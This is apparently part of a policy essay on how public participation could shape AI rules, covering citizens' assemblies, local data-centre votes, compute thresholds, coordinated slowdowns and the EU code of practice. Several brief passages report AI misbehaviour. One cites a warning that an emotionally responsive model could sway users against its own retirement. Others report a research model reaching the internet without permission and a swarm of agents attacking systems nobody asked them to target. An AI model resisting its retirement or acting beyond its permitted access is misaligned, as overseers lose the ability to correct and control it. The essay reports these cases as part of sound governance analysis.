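Landemore wants a global consultation on AI that begins online through AI companies' own models, because nobody else can reach so many people so quickly. She accepts that this would at first leave the companies in control of the tools that summarise the answers. Citizens' assemblies would later check and replace the early results.

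The companies have a serious argument that some limits shouldn't depend on a vote. OpenAI ranks the instructions its models follow and says it is less likely to adopt public proposals that affect the highest-ranking rules. People who judge one conversation at a time may not think about what happens when millions of people use the same feature. For example, a request for one persuasive political message can seem harmless, even if a system that sends a tailored message to every voter would be harmful.

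This reasoning is even stronger for biological weapons, because most of the people a weapon could harm would have no seat on the panel, and a later vote couldn't undo the damage. Another problem with voting is that a model like GPT-4o could sway a vote about itself. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model designed to be emotionally responsive can influence its users to oppose its retirement.

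These are good reasons to have firm limits, but they don't show that a company alone should set them. A legislature could also set them, and Abiri would say it has a better claim. Rose proposes that the public choose the values and priorities while experts work out the technical rules. Marta would be happy with a public instruction to prevent cyberattacks without stopping legitimate security work, but experts who couldn't tell her from a criminal might still turn that instruction into a complete ban.

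The companies' reply also limits what we can learn from the pilots about AI safety. If companies withhold their strictest safety rules from public input, most of the evidence will come from rules about tone, bias and politics rather than from rules meant to prevent a catastrophe.

### An experiment with real refusals

A company could test the claim by giving users the same refusal and telling them truthfully who made the rule behind it. But a rule normally has one author, so giving users different accounts of its origin would mean lying to most of them.

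The company could avoid this by dividing users into groups at random before anyone decides on the rules. A different body would then have real authority over each group.

| Group | Who decides what the model refuses | What users learn when it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company | The company made this rule |
| 2 | A panel of independent experts | Independent experts made this rule |
| 3 | A mini-public chosen by lot | A panel of citizens made this rule |
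| 4 | The company | Nothing about who made the rule |

All three bodies would consider the same list of perhaps 20 borderline requests. Researchers would study only the requests that all three had decided to refuse. Every group would receive the same refusals, except for one true sentence saying who made the rule. If the company also gave reasons, they would have to be the same for everyone, so that researchers didn't mistake the effect of better reasons for the effect of a better process.

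Before the panels met, researchers would ask users whether a model should help with each kind of request. Those who said yes to something the model later refused would be the decision losers. The researchers would also ask how much users trusted the company and whether they saw the issue as a moral one, since earlier studies suggest both could affect the results.

After a refusal, users would rate how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept and comply with the rule. They would also say who they thought had made the rule, which would show whether they had noticed the explanation. For the next month, the company would record how often users reworded the request to get around the refusal, complained or cancelled their subscriptions. In a follow-up survey, users would report whether they had taken the request to another model, which would count as non-compliance even if they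 had said they accepted the rule.

The experiment would have to be large. In the Swedish studies, the median effect of procedure on acceptance was about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.75 points, an invented but plausible figure, researchers would need about 1,200 decision losers in each group, or 4,800 across the four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between two groups. If 22% of users opposed the rules, as in the earlier example based on the RAND survey, about 22,000 users would have to take part and encounter a refusal, which is a small number for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

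The most important comparison would be between decision losers in the first and third groups. Both groups would have the same rule, so if those under the citizens' rule accepted it more readily, the process would be the reason. The expert group would show whether public participation adds anything that expert involvement does not. Americans say they trust independent experts most to regulate AI, so experts might raise acceptance just as much as citizens. In that case, acceptance would depend on taking the decision away from the company, and a panel of citizens would be only one way to do that.

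The company would have to leave out requests where a panel's mistake could cause serious harm, so the experiment couldn't cover the most dangerous uses of AI. The experiment would also leave out every request on which the citizens were more lenient than the company. Marta would care most about those requests, because public participation would have given her the tool back for them.

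## Public decisions on compute limits and deployment pauses

The company pilots gave people a small say over how AI models behave. American voters have had much more power to restrict data centres, because data centres need land and local governments control land use. Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres on November 3, 2026, and favoured limits in 40. Unlike most of the experiments, these votes had real consequences, and some of the losers had a lot of money at stake.

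### Data centres on the ballot

| What voters did on November 3 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full or partial ban | 17 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, later public votes or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement against data centres | 2 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement in favour | 7 |
| Rejected rezoning or another step towards building | 6 |
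| Rejected an extra review of new developments | 1 |

Half of the 40 results were bans or moratoria, and nine were only advisory. The one exception to voters' support for limits was in Harwood, North Dakota, where they turned down the extra review. Voters favoured limits in all six local measures decided before November. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a rule that the public must approve large tax-funded development districts, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026).

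In Ohio, data centre measures in Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton each passed with more than 70% of the vote, even though a group linked to the AI industry had campaigned heavily in the state (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). A poll the month before the vote found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

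Opposition to data centres had been building since 2025. Fortune (2025) reported a September poll in which only 44% of Americans said they would welcome one nearby. Anger about electricity bills helped Democrats win two seats that year on the commission that regulates Georgia's utilities. The governors elected in Georgia, Maine and Texas in November 2026 have called for a pause in construction.

Many campaigners turned to local votes after losing elsewhere. MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy, notes that communities across the country took up ballot measures after Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium. Although the veto was an ordinary use of the governor's powers, supporters of the moratorium didn't accept the outcome, and three Maine communities passed moratoriums of their own in November.

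### How the losers responded

Supporters and opponents of data centres in Trenton have each lost at some point. In 2025, the city changed its zoning to allow data centres in an industrial district and approved a project by the property developer Prologis that would need 250 megawatts. A nearby resident appealed in April 2026 and lost in June. In November, about 80% of voters approved a change to the city charter that bans data centres needing more than 25 megawatts.

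Prologis sued the city in federal court nine days later. It argued that the city can't apply the ban to a project that already has permits and has cost more than $42 million (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). Construction continued in the meantime (Knobel, 2026, *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*). Lawyers for residents had already demanded in writing that the city revoke the project's zoning certificate.

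Both sides call the process unfair, but for different reasons. The activist Lorie Blankenship accuses city officials of not being transparent and thinks the project should have required residents' approval. Prologis complains that voters changed the rules after it had started building. Most research on participation treats a process as fairer when more people have a say. A developer may care more about whether the authority sticks to its earlier decisions, and a referendum can make that less likely.

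Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* describes federal lawsuits in which developers elsewhere make similar complaints, alleging that city and county moratoria single them out and violate their right to due process. A judge dismissed one Tennessee suit partly because the developer had been inconsistent about what kind of property right it was claiming, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The developer can file again.

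Prologis sued even though 80% of voters supported the ban. That doesn't mean the vote had no effect, since Prologis would probably have sued if the city council had passed the same ban, and developers have sued over moratoria that local governments enacted. Dozens of votes and moratoria are now on record, so researchers could check whether developers sue less often after a public vote than after a council decision. They would have to account for the money already spent on each project, which probably matters most.

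Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, adopted new zoning rules for data centres in October 2026. In November, despite residents' opposition at a hearing, its planning commission voted 5–0 to approve a project that a group of companies had submitted before the rules changed. The commission's chairman said its job was to judge the application by the old rules, so residents could speak but had little chance of changing the result. One of the developers, Boyle Construction, said it was still trying to meet as many of the new requirements as possible because it wanted to be a good neighbour. This is a small example of a company going along with a restriction it could legally ignore, though saying so at a hearing also helps to get a permit.

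Nobody seems to have surveyed the voters who lost. In Trenton they were about one voter in five, and some may have wanted the jobs and tax revenue. How willing they are to accept the ban would be better evidence than the developers' actions about whether public participation makes restrictive rules more acceptable.

### Why these votes are weak evidence about safety limits

Like New York's moratorium, these votes were mostly not about AI safety. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) reports that activists raised concerns about energy costs, pollution, water use, noise and the loss of farmland.

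A local ban may only move computing power elsewhere. If Prologis gave up on Trenton and built a 250-megawatt data center in the next county, residents would get the quiet they voted for, but the ban would not reduce the world's computing power. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* warns that enough restrictions could substantially reduce AI capacity. A safety limit would need that reduction to work, whereas for most local campaigns it is a side effect.

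Local and national votes also differ in who gains and who loses. In a local vote on a data center, most voters would hear the cooling fans, and the main loser from a restriction is a company from elsewhere that has no vote. A national compute limit would give each person a small benefit that is hard to notice, while some voters might pay higher subscription prices. A majority willing to restrict an outside developer might be less willing to support a limit that also affects its own members.

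A poll closer to the safety question found that 63% of Americans favoured pausing both AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place, according to *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026). But the poll didn't measure how people who hadn't wanted a pause would react to one.

### Training thresholds in law

A limit on building restricts computing power indirectly. Lawmakers have also set thresholds for the computing power used to train a single model, measured in arithmetic operations. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses the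 same threshold as Biden's order to define a frontier model.

These thresholds trigger duties such as reporting and risk assessment. They don't forbid anyone from training a larger model, so they are restrictive only if a later law turns them into caps.

The public had little say in setting compute thresholds. The European Commission consulted the public before drafting the AI Act, but its 2021 draft contained no compute threshold. Negotiators from the EU's institutions added one in closed talks in late 2023. Biden's White House set its threshold by executive order, and California's legislature held an ordinary vote on SB 53. No government held a citizens' assembly or a referendum on where to set the thresholds. There has been no public outcry, probably because few people know that the thresholds exist and even fewer lose anything because of them.

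Technical change is a bigger problem for a fixed compute limit than public opinion is. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A rule that covered only models above 10²⁶ operations would miss all of these.

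backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. The post's author worries about proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If developers can train dangerous models with less, someone could do it on a cluster that nobody is watching. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan wrote "most" models, so Anthropic's very strongest may still have used more than 10²⁶. The threshold might then catch the leading model of the day and miss the ones just behind it.

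A compute cap chosen by an assembly would become less effective if developers needed less computing power to reach the same capability. Suppose the government adopts an assembly's recommended cap of 10²⁶ operations and, for illustration, the computing power needed for a given level of capability halves every year. After two years, developers could match the capability of a 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁶ / 4 = 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the cap. If officials leave the cap unchanged, it no longer does what the assembly wanted. If they lower it, opponents can say that the government has replaced the public's decision with its own. That accusation could make the rule less acceptable to people who opposed it, since in the Irish experiment on basic income, an assembly clearly raised losers' acceptance only when the final decision followed its advice.

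An assembly could avoid the problem by deciding what the compute cap should prevent and how officials should update it, and letting officials set the number. Each update would then carry out the assembly's recommendation. Opponents would still have to believe that officials had kept to the cap's purpose, which is harder to check than whether they had kept to a number.

AI companies are discussing measures that may stay useful for longer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. For instance, pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the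 second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

Few citizens could say what loss a safe model should have, but they could have useful opinions on the other half of the proposal, which is how much a company should have to understand about its models before going further. As it stands, the companies would decide that themselves.

### The race as a stag hunt

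Limits on training and pauses both face the objection that rivals will carry on. Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a way round this in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They describe two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the second race as an excuse for the first, saying that if they slow down, China wins.

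Landemore and Tang think both races resemble a stag hunt, a game theory problem from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a poor but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag and will settle for a hare only if they expect someone else to leave. In the AI version, the stag is a shared slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

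Invented payoffs for one of two rivals make the idea more exact.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You slow down** | 4 | 0 |
| **You race** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival slows down. Slowing down is worth 4*p* to you on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* is more than two thirds. If you are fairly sure your rival will slow down, you have reason to do the same without being forced.

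The argument depends on racing alone being worth 3. If it were worth 5, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which reassurance achieves nothing. Trump seems to see it that way. In September 2026 he told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Landemore and Tang would answer that a lead is worth less than he thinks if it might ruin everyone, including the leader. They would be making a claim about how dangerous AI is, so a government that doubts the danger has no reason to accept their description of the game.

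Assurance is clearly harder among many companies than between two. With seven developers, each has to trust six others. If each of the six were 90% likely to hold back, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them would is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, which is below the two thirds needed in the example. To reach two thirds, each would have to be about 94% likely to hold back. This may be too pessimistic, because a small developer might not be able to spoil a slowdown by itself.

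### A witness for both sides

If the races are stag hunts, the way to end them is assurance, which Landemore and Tang think requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Verification has begun, with Anthropic and OpenAI promising independent evaluators access to their systems much like an employee's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things for such evaluators to monitor, including how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power.

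Larsen and Dean argue, though, that the basic version of their own disclosure scheme could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Capable models also become easier to hide as they need less computing power.

Landemore and Tang worry instead that AI companies hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply. Rival companies have little reason to trust the resulting reports, and rival governments have even less. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

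An assembly might not do this better than other bodies. Its members couldn't inspect a training run, so they would depend on the evaluators. If Beijing distrusts the evaluators, having a hundred citizens repeat their findings may not help. An international inspectorate with staff from both countries could solve the problem of who pays the evaluators without an assembly. Defenders could reply that juries also depend on expert witnesses and can still tell when a witness is hiding something, but people trust juries partly because they know the courts that run them, and a world assembly would have to build that trust first.

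A global assembly's membership would also invite suspicion. In the second Irish experiment, over-representing graduates by just five percentage points removed most of the gain in acceptance. A government that wanted to reject a global assembly could object to much more, such as who ran the lottery, who paid for the translators and whether Chinese members felt free to speak.

Some critics doubt that temporary assemblies are the right tool. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, argues that research on AI and democracy relies too heavily on random selection and deliberation, and names Landemore's work as an example. It recommends studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together. This criticism has some force for deployment pauses, because someone has to monitor a pause for as long as it lasts and a temporary assembly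 will have disbanded.

Even if the proposal worked, it wouldn't be an example of the fair process effect. In a stag hunt, a company that trusts its rivals prefers the slowdown, so it isn't a decision loser. The losers would be other people, such as investors who wanted to get ahead, patients waiting for a treatment, and users like Marta, the security tester. Landemore and Tang's argument explains why rivals might keep to a pause, but it doesn't show that Marta would mind it less.

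Supporters of global assemblies have only started to build what such a plan would need. The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to make community assemblies and worldwide deliberation part of international AI governance. Its backers include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly. It published a whitepaper in July 2026 and recommendations for the next UN dialogue on AI governance, and in September it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

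### Pauses that can't wait

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Axios reported an earlier two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which OpenAI announced in August. OpenAI decided on both pauses itself. Its account of the later pause, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), also describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

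No assembly could have done this in time. South Korea's deliberation on its two reactors took about three months, far longer than either 35 seconds or the 11 days of OpenAI's entire September pause. In her earlier proposal for a global consultation, Landemore concedes that there may not be enough time for full assemblies. But even the quickest of the proposal's three stages, a mass consultation through AI models, would take months to produce an interim draft. The finished document would have no more legal force than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Countries and companies that ignored it would damage their reputations and might lose access to chips or joint safety research.

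Secrecy is another obstacle, as it would be for an assembly on attack code. Details of how a model had escaped its limits could help someone repeat the escape. If members heard those details in private, there would be less reason to use an assembly instead of a few officials with security clearance.

### Settling the rules before an emergency

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, answers both problems by separating four tasks. The first is to decide what a society values and how much risk it will accept for those values. Assemblies suit this task because it is a moral question and they can take their time. The second is to work out what went wrong in a technical incident, which Xiyue leaves to specialists because it needs speed, expertise and sometimes secrecy.

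The third task, choosing an emergency response, needs both speed and public authority. Xiyue suggests that an assembly help set the limits of emergency action in advance, so that officials can act quickly within them. An assembly can again take its time with the fourth task, reviewing afterwards whether the institutions acted legitimately.

If the law had required it, the process might have worked like this in September. A year earlier, an assembly recommends that a developer must halt any model that gets onto the internet without permission, tell a regulator within a day, and keep the model halted until outside specialists have found the cause. Parliament makes these rules law. When the incident happens, engineers stop the model in 35 seconds without consulting anyone. Some months later, a new panel of citizens hears what the company did and publishes its opinion, leaving out details that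 would help an attacker.

Values and diagnosis are hard to separate. Suppose the assembly decides that a model must stop if it has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. One team of specialists puts the chance at 1 in 5,000 and another at 1 in 200. Whoever chooses between the two estimates decides whether the model stops. The assembly could rule in advance that the higher estimate counts unless specialists show it is mistaken. That is a judgement about how cautious to be, which citizens are as entitled to make as anyone. But an assembly can't foresee every such choice, so specialists will make the rest.

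Triggers based on events are easier to apply than triggers based on probabilities. Two engineers may disagree about a 1 in 1,000 risk but are likely to agree on whether a model reached the internet. But an event trigger works only after something has gone wrong.

Nobody has tested whether people accept a pause more readily when it follows rules that an assembly set beforehand. In research outside AI, Lind, Kanfer and Earley found that being heard even after a decision can make the process seem fairer, so a later review might be worth something to those who opposed the pause. Advance rules would also let decision-makers follow the assembly's recommendation in an emergency, when there is no time to ask for one. But the public would be only very indirectly involved in the decision. People would have to accept a halt that engineers ordered under a law based on the advice of people they never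 met, for reasons they may not be allowed to know.

People who use AI models may not need much persuading to accept a short pause in training. A pause of 11 days would barely affect them, since they could go on using the models already on sale. A longer pause would affect them more, but it would also leave more time to consult the public. Even if the pause started within seconds, the decision about whether to end it could be slower. An assembly could recommend letting specialists order a pause of up to 60 days and requiring a panel of citizens to approve anything longer. The panel would meet while the pause was still in force, as citizens did in South Korea and Cambridge. If the panel took three months to decide, the developer would lose that time even if the panel then voted to let training resume.

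## Whether AI developers accept rules made with public input

A compute limit or a training pause binds only the few companies that build the most capable models. The public's reasons for accepting such a rule differ from those companies' reasons for complying with it. In Trenton, about 80% of voters approved a limit on data centres, and Prologis sued nine days later.

If the aim is to persuade AI companies, public participation also gives a say to the wrong people. A citizens' assembly on compute limits might hear a developer as a witness, but the developer would have no vote and might feel that amateurs were deciding its future. Evidence on how companies react to a fair hearing has to come from cases in which they received one.

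Most research on procedural justice in tax and business regulation is about how inspectors and tax officials apply existing rules. A developer might cooperate more with polite, consistent inspectors whether or not it cares who wrote the rules. The evidence on rule-making comes from US environmental regulation, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

### When companies help write the rule

A US agency normally drafts a rule, publishes it and invites comments. In negotiated rulemaking, a committee first tries to agree on a draft. Its members come from regulated companies, trade associations, citizen groups and the agency (Coglianese, *Assessing Consensus*, 1997). If they reach agreement, the agency typically proposes that draft and then takes public comments as usual. Supporters expected fewer lawsuits, because companies would have little reason to challenge a rule they had helped write.

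Coglianese compared negotiated rules with conventional ones from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

| | Negotiated rules | Conventional rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to complete | 1,013 days | 1,108 days |
| Share challenged in court | 50% (6 of 12) | 26% of all rules, 35% of major ones |

Negotiation saved 95 days, or about 9%, and the negotiated rules ended up in court more often. But there were only 12 negotiated rules, so the difference in lawsuits could be due to chance. If each had the same 35% risk of a lawsuit as a major conventional rule, there would still be about a 21% chance that six or more of them would face one. The figures are no evidence that negotiation prevents lawsuits, but they don't show that it causes them either.

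Philip Harter, an early advocate of the method, disputes the figures. Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, report his argument that Coglianese used the wrong start and end dates for some rules and counted one that the agency had abandoned. Harter estimates the time saved at about 32%. He also points out that none of the negotiated rules challenged in court matched what the committee had agreed. Companies may have sued because the EPA departed from the agreement. That would fit the Irish experiment on basic income, in which an assembly did little to increase acceptance when it was overruled.

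Freeman and Langbein think satisfaction matters more than speed or lawsuits. They summarise a study in which Neil Kerwin and Laura Langbein interviewed more than 100 people who had worked on eight negotiated EPA rules. The researchers then asked the same questions of people who had worked on six conventional rules, matched for subject, complexity and depth of disagreement. Nobody had to compare the two methods, so the answers don't depend on people's opinions about which is better.

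The negotiators gave the process an average rating of 2.1 on a scale from −5 to +5, and 79% rated it positively. Negotiators from business, environmental groups and government were all more satisfied than participants in conventional rulemaking. Yet they had about as much influence over the agency as those participants did.

Participants liked negotiation mostly because they thought it had produced a better rule than they would otherwise have got. Those who rated the rule's net benefit to their own organisation one point higher rated the process 0.3 points higher on average. A company that rated the benefit at +4 would thus rate the process 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 points higher than one that rated it at −1. Some of the difference in satisfaction remained after the researchers accounted for these benefits. Freeman and Langbein attribute the remainder to learning and to trust built face to face, though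 they concede that the study can't isolate the cause.

Participants' satisfaction is also weaker evidence of acceptance than it seems. The Regulatory Review's *Satisfaction Is Not the Same as Policy Success* warns that a rule may please all the participants because it is the least they could all agree on. The interviews measured what participants thought of the rule, whereas lawsuits are a closer measure of what companies did about it. Negotiation showed no clear advantage in reducing lawsuits.

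### The EU's code of practice

The nearest equivalent in AI is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, academics, rights holders and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Much of the code concerns documentation and risk management, so companies might react more strongly to a cap on their computing power.

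Developers had much more access to the drafting than civil society groups did. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, describes workshops where developers met the chairs of the drafting groups. About 350 other organisations could not attend. In the larger meetings, these organisations submitted questions in advance, voted on which ones the chairs should answer, and could react to speakers only with emojis.

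Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed developers. Both complaints can be true, because developers were outnumbered but had better access.

About 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, were among the first to sign the European Commission's AI code in August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta announced that it would not sign it. Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to innovation, and it argued that the code's requirements went beyond the AI Act.

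The fair process effect can't easily explain who signed. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI were all reportedly invited to the developers' workshops, so they had a similar chance to be heard, but of the five, only Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not the ones on transparency and copyright, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. All three chapters came from the same drafting process, so xAI seems to have based its choice on their content.

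The Commission promises that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways, so Google's signature doesn't mean that it thinks the law is legitimate. The AI Act binds Meta even though it refused to sign, and Meta may still comply.

Meta did sign the White House accord in September 2026, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That agreement was also voluntary, but its terms were more favorable to companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums them up as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Meta thus accepted an agreement that left companies to supervise themselves after rejecting the text that came from the broader consultation. The comparison is loose, since the two documents came 14 months apart and few American companies want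 to publicly refuse a president.

### Slowing down if rivals do

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They did so without a referendum or a citizens' assembly.

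Companies' willingness to slow down should depend on how a limit is made if a fair process persuades them, and on whether the limit also binds their rivals if competition matters more. The September statements fit the second prediction much better.

Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only the first on its own. That step, access for outside evaluators, doesn't itself slow anything down. The second step would limit the pace of progress but depends on coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third would extend coordination to authoritarian governments. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic states the condition more plainly in an essay quoted by Lawfare, which says the company expects to slow down or pause if its closest competitors verifiably do the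 same.

A restriction can cost a developer its lead if it doesn't also apply to rivals. Suppose a developer is 45 days ahead of its closest rival. If it alone must wait 60 days before using a new model, it falls 15 days behind. If both must wait 60 days, it stays 45 days ahead.

Competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, which forbids many deals that limit competition. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, lists output restrictions and information sharing among the legal concerns, and surveys reforms that would protect companies cooperating on safety. Developers that want to slow down therefore have a reason to welcome a government rule. Hours after Amodei's essay, Anthropic's head of public policy called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked.

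As in the stag hunt, such a company isn't a decision loser. It would probably accept a limit that bound all its rivals, whether an assembly, a minister or a regulator wrote it. Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants more than equal treatment. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* likewise argues that safety rules could protect established companies from competitors. If the critics are right, Anthropic still supports the rules because it likes the outcome.

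AI companies sometimes slow down despite competition. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, and Anthropic later delayed training and releases without waiting for anyone else. But Anthropic's 14-day wait was far shorter than Amodei had recommended, which is consistent with concern about rivals. Both companies also made these decisions themselves, so the decisions provide little evidence of how companies react to rules made by others.

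The statements also do not rule out that a fair process affects whether developers accept a rule. A developer might accept a limit because it binds everyone, yet sue if the government refused to hear its evidence on how to measure computing power. To test for this effect, researchers would need to compare rules that bind all competitors equally but were made with different amounts of input from them.

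### How public backing could affect companies indirectly

Public participation could influence even a company that doesn't care whether the process was fair. A referendum or a well-known citizens' assembly can show politicians that voters want a rule. Politicians then have more to lose if they repeal it or fail to enforce it, and companies that expect the rule to last have more reason to comply.

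Suppose, with invented numbers, that repealing a compute limit would be worth $100 million to a developer and that a lobbying campaign costs $10 million. If the campaign has a 20% chance of success, its expected gain is 0.20 × 100 − 10 = $10 million. If visible public support for the limit cuts that chance to 5%, its expected loss is 10 − 0.05 × 100 = $5 million. The developer may then drop the campaign even though it dislikes the limit as much as before.

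Some evidence suggests that public pressure affects AI companies. Berkowitz reports that Amodei's September essay came amid "a sudden surge of public and congressional outrage", after an Anthropic employee resigned with a public warning. Landemore and Tang note that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to support an international slowdown. But Amodei gives other reasons for his change of mind, including AI's growing role in building its successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. Outrage also differs from participation, since an angry public can put pressure on a company without anyone holding an assembly.

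The route also depends on politicians fearing voters more than they fear companies. In France, 83% of the public supported the climate assembly's dividend tax, but Macron vetoed it. American politicians may also have little to fear from voters on AI, since few voters rank it among their most important issues.

Rules can come under attack even after an elected parliament has passed them. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the industry's lobbying positions with the Digital Omnibus, a set of Commission proposals that would change the EU's rules on data protection and AI. Researchers could study whether rules that the public helped write survive such campaigns more often than others. In the United States, they could track whether local governments weaken voter-approved bans on data centres less often than bans that a council passed by itself.

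### The risk of giving companies more say

A government could try to win companies over directly by giving them a larger part in drafting, but they could use it to weaken the rule. In lobby papers sent to EU member states, Google and Microsoft both argued that the code should move large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that developers must address to the optional ones. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, they used identical words. The third draft made that change. It also replaced a duty to check the copyright status of outside data with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about it.

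These findings come from campaigners who want stricter rules, and they rely partly on anonymous interviews. A draft that matches a company's request may also have changed for other reasons. But members of the European Parliament made a similar complaint, calling the watering down of the AI Act through the code a "dangerous, undemocratic move", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). They thought the drafters were narrowing a law that elected legislators had already agreed on.

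The code was especially vulnerable because it was voluntary. One civil society representative said the drafters had to give the companies enough to get them to sign, since a code that none of them signed would have been "a joke". When companies sign a text after winning concessions, their signatures are poor evidence that a fair hearing made them accept rules they disliked.

The American study is more reassuring. When asked who had too much influence over negotiated rules, participants named business 27% of the time, the EPA 26% and environmental groups 17%. They saw undue influence about as often in conventional rulemaking. But participants can miss influence out of their sight, and large companies could afford far more research than their opponents. The design of the process may also matter, since the American committees had companies and their critics negotiate together, while the EU gave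 developers separate workshops.

Separate access for developers can also reduce other groups' support for a rule. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the EU process, and the European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the procedures flawed and favourable to the AI industry. In the Dutch experiments on carbon storage, people were less willing to accept a board's advice when the board had heard only from industry. A government that seeks developers' agreement in private could therefore gain a few signatures but lose some of the public support that makes a rule hard to repeal.

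It could reduce that risk by first settling the purpose of a rule, through parliament or an assembly, and then consulting companies on how to carry out the rule. Developers know best how to count the operations in a training run, and they could advise on that in meetings their critics also attend. They would have no private opportunity to bargain over whether the limit should exist.

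## When participation changes nothing: tokenistic processes

Developers had enough access to the drafters of the EU's code of practice to get some of what they wanted. But members of the public who answer a government's questions about AI rarely know whether their answers could change anything. If their answers couldn't, asking may fail to win over opponents of a rule, or make them angrier than if the government had never asked.

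### Power over the result

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), by a former US government adviser on citizen participation, is the best-known account of tokenistic participation. It contrasts the "empty ritual" of taking part with real power over the outcome, and ranks eight forms of participation by how much of that power citizens have.

| Rung | What citizens do | Arnstein's label |
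|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Hold most of the votes | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate with officials | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | Advise, while officials keep the right to decide | Tokenism |
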